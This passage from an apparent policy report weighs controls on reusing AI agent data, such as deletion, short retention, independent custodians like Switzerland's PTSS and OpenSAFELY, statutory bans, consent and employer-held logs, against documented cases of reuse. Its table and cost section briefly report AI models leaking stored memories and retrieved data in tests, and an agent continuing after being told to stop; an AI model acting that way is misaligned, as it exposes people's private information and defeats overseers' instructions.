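Deletion offers stronger protection, because an administrator cannot relabel an entry that nobody can decrypt. Ameur and colleagues designed their system to withstand a dishonest operator or a seized server, but only after deletion. The firm would therefore have to destroy the key to the referral letter when the clinic confirms the appointment, before it has another use for the letter.

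## Which controls would have stopped the documented cases

Once the logistics firm destroys the encryption key to the referral letter, nobody can read the letter, whether to reuse it or to find out why a booking went wrong. Other controls leave investigators more evidence but block fewer new uses.

The table covers eight controls and the four routes to a new use. Each cell gives a case that the control would or would not have stopped if it had been in place from the start. The last column relies on tests of models, because in all the real cases people decided to reuse, sell or demand data.

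| Control | The holder's own new use | Transfer to someone else | Demand from an authority | The agent's own reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retention | Yes. Amazon would have had no children's recordings to train on. | Partly. Avast would have had no histories to sell, but trackers copied chat titles during the visit. | Yes. The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs did not affect customers with zero data retention. | Partly. Models in CIMemories would have had no memories to leak, but agents in CI-Work leaked what they had just retrieved. |
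| Short retention | Partly. A memory from 2025 could not have helped choose a ChatGPT ad in 2026, but a recent one could. | Partly. Character.AI would have had fewer chats to sell, but Omnicom bought a continuing feed from Avast. | Partly. Late demands find nothing, but a judge suspended ChatGPT's deletions. | Partly. GPT-5 leaked more as its memory filled with facts that its tasks did not need. |
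| Memory separated by purpose | Partly. It might have kept Twitter's security numbers out of advertising if the mixing was inadvertent, as Twitter said. | No. GM chose to sell its driving data. | No. Singapore kept TraceTogether data apart from police records, and the police could still demand it. | Partly. Leaks between areas of life fell with two of the three models that Liu and Ding tested. |
| Customer holds storage and keys | Partly. It stops the provider, but Accenture used its own staff's log-in data. | Partly. The provider has nothing to sell, but employers' monitoring vendors shared workers' details. | No. TraceTogether data was on people's own phones, and the police could order them to hand it over. | No. Models in CIMemories leaked from their prompts, wherever the memories had been before. |
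| Logged reviewer access | No. Software matched Twitter's phone numbers with advertisers' lists, so no reviewer opened them. | No. GM sold its data under contracts. | No. A log would have recorded the handover of 20 million ChatGPT conversations without preventing it. | No. Agents in CI-Work were allowed to read what they leaked. |
| Statutory ban | Partly. Amazon allegedly kept children's recordings despite a law against it. | Partly. GM went on selling data after California's purpose rule took effect. | Yes, if it overrides other laws, as Australia's ban on police use of COVIDSafe data did. | No. Nobody intended the leaks in CI-Work, so a penalty would have deterred nobody. |
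| Independent custodian | Yes, if the holder keeps no copy. Amazon could not have trained on recordings it did not have. | Yes, on the same condition. Avast could not have sold histories it did not have. | Partly. It could have rejected improper requests for American tax records, but the Swiss custodian passes on valid orders. | No. An agent needs its memory at hand, as the models in CIMemories did. |
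| Fresh consent | Partly. Twitter's users could have refused, but GitHub counts silence as agreement. | Partly. GM's drivers could have refused, but people who appear in a Copilot user's files have no say. | No. Singapore's police did not need the phone owner's agreement. | Partly. A person who approves each message can delete a fact, but agents can also send messages unreviewed. |

The "No" cells are better supported than the "Yes" cells, because a single failure shows that a control is unreliable, while a single success is much weaker evidence that it works. Australia's ban, for example, held for little more than two years, on data that hardly anyone wanted.

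The table understates the value of logged access because logging is mainly useful against snooping, such as a manager browsing Meta's exposed tables. Logs also provide evidence when another control fails, but that evidence is weak if the company under suspicion keeps the only log. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a company that calls its logs complete and tamper-proof needs another party to hold the keys and a checkpoint, which is a saved fingerprint of the log at one moment. Somebody must also compare the log with a record that the agent does not write. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an internal audit that relies on the provider's own logs and the same family of models, and in the worst case that audit finds nothing.

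### How to draft a ban on other uses

A statutory ban needs to list the permitted uses and define how far each one extends. Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* let health officials use COVIDSafe data for contact tracing "only to the extent required" for that purpose. A contact tracer who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity would have committed a crime, even though tracers had lawful access to the data.

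The drafters also have to decide who can add to the list. Under the Singaporean bill that Tan defended in parliament, a minister could extend the protection to other contact-tracing systems by order, but only a new act of parliament could add to the seven categories of offence for which the police could have the data. By contrast, UK ministers can add to the 2025 list of compatible purposes by regulation.

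Existing legal powers can also defeat a limit, as one did to Singapore's original promise. Both countries' laws overrode such powers, and Singapore's bill also let people refuse orders that broke the new limits.

Germany's motorway toll for trucks is a longer test of a statutory ban. The toll law, as quoted in a 2005 paper by the German parliament's research service, banned transferring, using or seizing toll data under any other law. According to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, parliament approved the toll system only on this condition, and the interior ministry later worked on a bill to lift the ban. The act that replaced the toll law in 2011 repeated the ban. Detectives have an obvious interest in where trucks go, so the toll is better evidence for statutory bans than COVIDSafe. A legislature can still repeal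 such a ban, as the EU showed when it opened Eurodac to the police.

A ban protects only the data its definitions cover. Singapore's bill left out anonymised data and the visitor logs that private companies kept for themselves. Australia's left out what contact tracers learned by other means, such as interviewing an infected person. A ban on reusing agent "transcripts" would also leave out the memory note about the cardiologist unless it covered summaries and anything else that software derives from the transcripts.

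Drafters also have to allow for data that investigators collect by accident. Australian police who lawfully seized a phone containing COVIDSafe data could use the phone's other contents as evidence, but they could not look at the app's data and had to delete it as soon as practicable. A similar clause would help an employee whose laptop holds both the evidence police want and months of agent sessions.

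The Australian penalties included prison for individuals and a fine of up to 300 penalty units (A$63,000 at the time), whereas Twitter and GM paid their penalties as companies. An engineer whose manager asks for a forbidden search has a much better reason to refuse if she could be prosecuted herself.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from selling or sharing what users type, or using it to choose advertisements for other products. The supplier may share health information with a contractor it needs to run the chatbot, if both follow federal health privacy rules. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can also make the supplier give up the money it earned, which can make the reuse unprofitable even if the fine is small.

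However, the Utah law does not mention training on the chats, so a supplier can apparently still train on them. The law also has no clause on warrants. It covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT only if the supplier offers it for mental health help or a reasonable person would expect such help from it.

Even a strict ban on sharing data can fail if the organisation that holds the data also decides which requests qualify for an exception. After the Watergate scandal, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address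 field, even if it was not a real postcode.

*IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy. An appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026 and criticised the lack of any individual review. The ban eventually worked, but only after outside groups had sued and ICE had the addresses.

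### Independent custodians

An independent custodian is an organisation that controls access to records and does not answer to those who want to use them. The IRS is not one, because it belongs to the same administration that wanted the addresses.

Since 1998, Swiss police and prosecutors have sent their telecoms surveillance orders to the Post and Telecommunications Surveillance Service (PTSS) instead of directly to phone companies. PTSS staff make a formal check of each order, pass it to the company and make sure that the investigators receive the data. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Surveillance of Post and Telecommunications* (2016), the service takes no instructions and belongs to the justice department only for administrative purposes. It gives the authority that ordered the surveillance, or that later directs the proceedings, access to the data from the case, according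 to the text of the Act on Lawbrary.

A missing address is an error of form, so a body like this would probably have rejected many of ICE's requests, but it has to pass on valid orders. Real-time surveillance in Switzerland rose by 46% in 2024 and retrospective surveillance by 24% (PTSS, 2025). The Swiss intelligence service has also been able to order surveillance through PTSS since 2017. PTSS was not set up to reduce surveillance, so these increases don't mean that it is lax. A custodian like PTSS can protect data only as far as the law it applies does.

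Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a system for studying the records of family doctors' patients in England, never see the records. They develop their code on dummy data and publish it. The system then runs the code on the real records in a secure environment and returns tables and graphs. A public dashboard lists every job, what it does and who requested it, according to the Bennett Institute (2025) at Oxford. The OpenSAFELY team argues that this lets anyone confirm that researchers have used the data only for the approved purpose. No AI provider currently offers as strong a check on its own reuse of conversations.

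A doctors' practice with legitimate concerns can switch off access to the records, according to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025). But the custodian's remit can grow. OpenSAFELY began as a response to COVID-19, and the government has since directed NHS England to provide the service for "COVID-19 and other purposes", according to Millwood Surgery's *OpenSAFELY Privacy Notice*. The new research may well be worthwhile, and the dashboard makes it visible, but the government widened the purpose without asking each patient.

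Findata, Finland's permit authority for the reuse of health and social data, receives about 300 applications a year, a third of them from the private sector, and successful applicants work with the data on a secure server (ICT&health, *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare*). *Secondary Use of Health Data* (Vilpponen, Piirainen and colleagues, 2024) describes the laws and security rules behind this system, though two of its four authors work for Findata. The Finnish medicines agency, which grants some permits itself, charges applicants by the hour for extracting data (Fimea, *Data access authorisations*), so users pay part of the cost of protecting it.

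A custodian for AI agents could store monitoring logs and run the provider's detection software on them. The provider would receive alerts but could not train on the conversations, and a customer planning an attack could not delete the evidence. The custodian could also compare accounts at different companies, which is difficult when each customer keeps its own logs.

Copying the health systems exactly would not work. People can assess Findata's six or so applications a week by hand, but monitoring software may check millions of requests a day, so the custodian would have to approve each program in advance. OpenSAFELY publishes its code, but publishing a misuse detector would help attackers avoid it, so the custodian would have to inspect the detector in private and outsiders would have to trust that inspection. The custodian would also hold many companies' conversations, which would attract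 hackers and give the police a single place to send warrants.

### How people respond to changed terms

Fresh consent means asking people before using their records for a new purpose and excluding anyone who does not agree. Most people do not respond to changed terms. In December 2012, Facebook invited about a billion users to vote on policy changes, including one that would let it share data with affiliates such as Instagram. Around 669,000 people voted, roughly 0.07% of users, and 88% of them opposed the changes. The vote was binding only if 30% of users took part, so Facebook went ahead.

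One reason is that few people read the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses that let the network share data with employers and take a first-born child as payment. The students were joining a new service, but there is little reason to think people read more carefully when a service they already use changes its terms.

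People do react when a change becomes news. In January 2021, millions of people downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram after WhatsApp told users to accept new terms. Many users feared that Facebook would read their private messages, though the change mainly concerned messages to businesses. WhatsApp postponed its deadline from February to May. In June 2021, after newspapers reported a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data, and the government postponed the plan. These protests also protected people who had done nothing, but they depended on journalists noticing the change.

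Because most people do nothing when asked for consent, the default largely decides the result. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz, Martin Degeling and colleagues tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if notices followed the GDPR's principles of privacy by default and separate consent for each purpose. The study covered cookies, not agent traces, and users might agree more readily to something that improves the agent. But the result suggests that asking for fresh consent prevents almost all reuse when silence means no, and does little more than inform users when silence means yes. Anthropic and GitHub both made training the default.

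A refusal may also cover less than the person thinks. English patients can keep their records out of OpenSAFELY by opting out with their own doctor's practice. They can also register a National Data Opt-Out, but this does not automatically apply when researchers use pseudonymised data. Someone who registered only the national opt-out could reasonably believe that researchers no longer use their records. The logistics employee also cannot consent for the eight other people in her mail search.

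### What each control costs investigators

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did and why. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the plans an agent rejected. Under a no-retention rule, most of this evidence would not exist. Investigators would miss attacks spread over many requests and could not explain why an agent kept working after someone told it to stop. The Tumbler Ridge families would have no conversations to show a court. Short retention preserves recent evidence but deletes the records needed to detect a slow attack or follow up a tip that arrives two months late.

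Separating records by purpose slows investigators down. If the logistics firm suspects that someone has stolen the employee's login, its security team has to search the medical, shift-planning and travel logs separately, and might miss a pattern that appears only when the logs are combined. Logging reviewers' access adds the least burden, mainly the time it takes to record a reason for opening each conversation.

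When customers store the conversations themselves, they also have to investigate the alerts. A large bank has security staff on duty at night, but the logistics firm may have one technician, who finds the alert on Monday morning after an attacker has been active all weekend. The provider cannot investigate for the firm unless the firm shares the conversations.

A statutory ban can stop disclosures that most people would want. Australia's Act had no exception for saving a life. If the same rules had covered chat logs, an OpenAI employee who warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge account would have committed a crime. Drafters could add an exception for credible threats, but each exception is also a way for the data to reach the police. A ban could also block audits for bias, such as Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of hospital risk scores.

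A custodian adds delay. Code written on dummy data finds only what its author thought to look for, while an investigator who reads real conversations can notice a new kind of attack. Consent works better for secondary uses, such as training classifiers, than for basic misuse monitoring, because attackers would refuse.

Keeping less detail can reduce some of these drawbacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and recommends tamper protection only for the records that an audit depends on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a different view of the record for each role. Developers could see detailed steps and errors, and auditors could see permissions and software versions. Somebody affected by an action would see only that action, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to complain.

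*Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further by having the receiving party sign a record of what the agent did. The clinic would sign a receipt for the cardiology booking, and the agent's owner could verify it with its own keys. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt. The logistics firm could then delete its trace and still prove that the agent had made the booking, though the receipt would not explain why the agent chose Thursday.

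### When the employer holds the logs

Customer-held logs protect the firm from its provider, but they can leave its staff worse off. If Anthropic's software flags the cardiology trace under the 30-day rule, a reviewer who has never met the employee and has no say over her pay may read it. When the firm stores the conversations itself, her manager's colleagues can open them, and the firm could use them in its next appraisals. The documented cases of reuse against staff, such as Accenture's log-in counts, involve employers, not AI providers.

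The firm also receives the legal demands. On 13 November 2026 the German parliament passed a law that lets two of the country's intelligence services order private companies to hand over vehicle data. According to *German secret services can now access sensors in cars* (Monroy, 2026), these companies include freight forwarders, and they must answer without delay and may not tell the people concerned. *Die Auto-Branche als verlängerter Arm der Geheimdienste* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the law covers telemetry, sensor data and data on the behaviour of drivers and passengers, and that car industry associations want more clarity about its scope.

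The law concerns vehicles, not agents. But if the logistics firm were in Germany and its agent planned deliveries, the tool traces could contain each truck's position and each driver's speed. The firm might have to hand these over, and it could not warn the drivers. An access log that staff representatives can read would not help if the firm had to omit the request.

Two measures would return some control to the staff. Legislators could copy the part of Australia's Act that made it a crime to require anyone to use COVIDSafe, or to dismiss or refuse to hire someone for not using it. An equivalent rule for agents would bar employers from punishing staff who switch off the agent's memory. The firm could also split the encryption key, so that the security team and a staff representative must act together to open an individual's trace. The automatic scan for stolen logins could use a separate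 key and continue as before. If the scan flagged the employee's account, the security team would have to reach the representative before reading her trace, which could take hours while a thief was still logged in.
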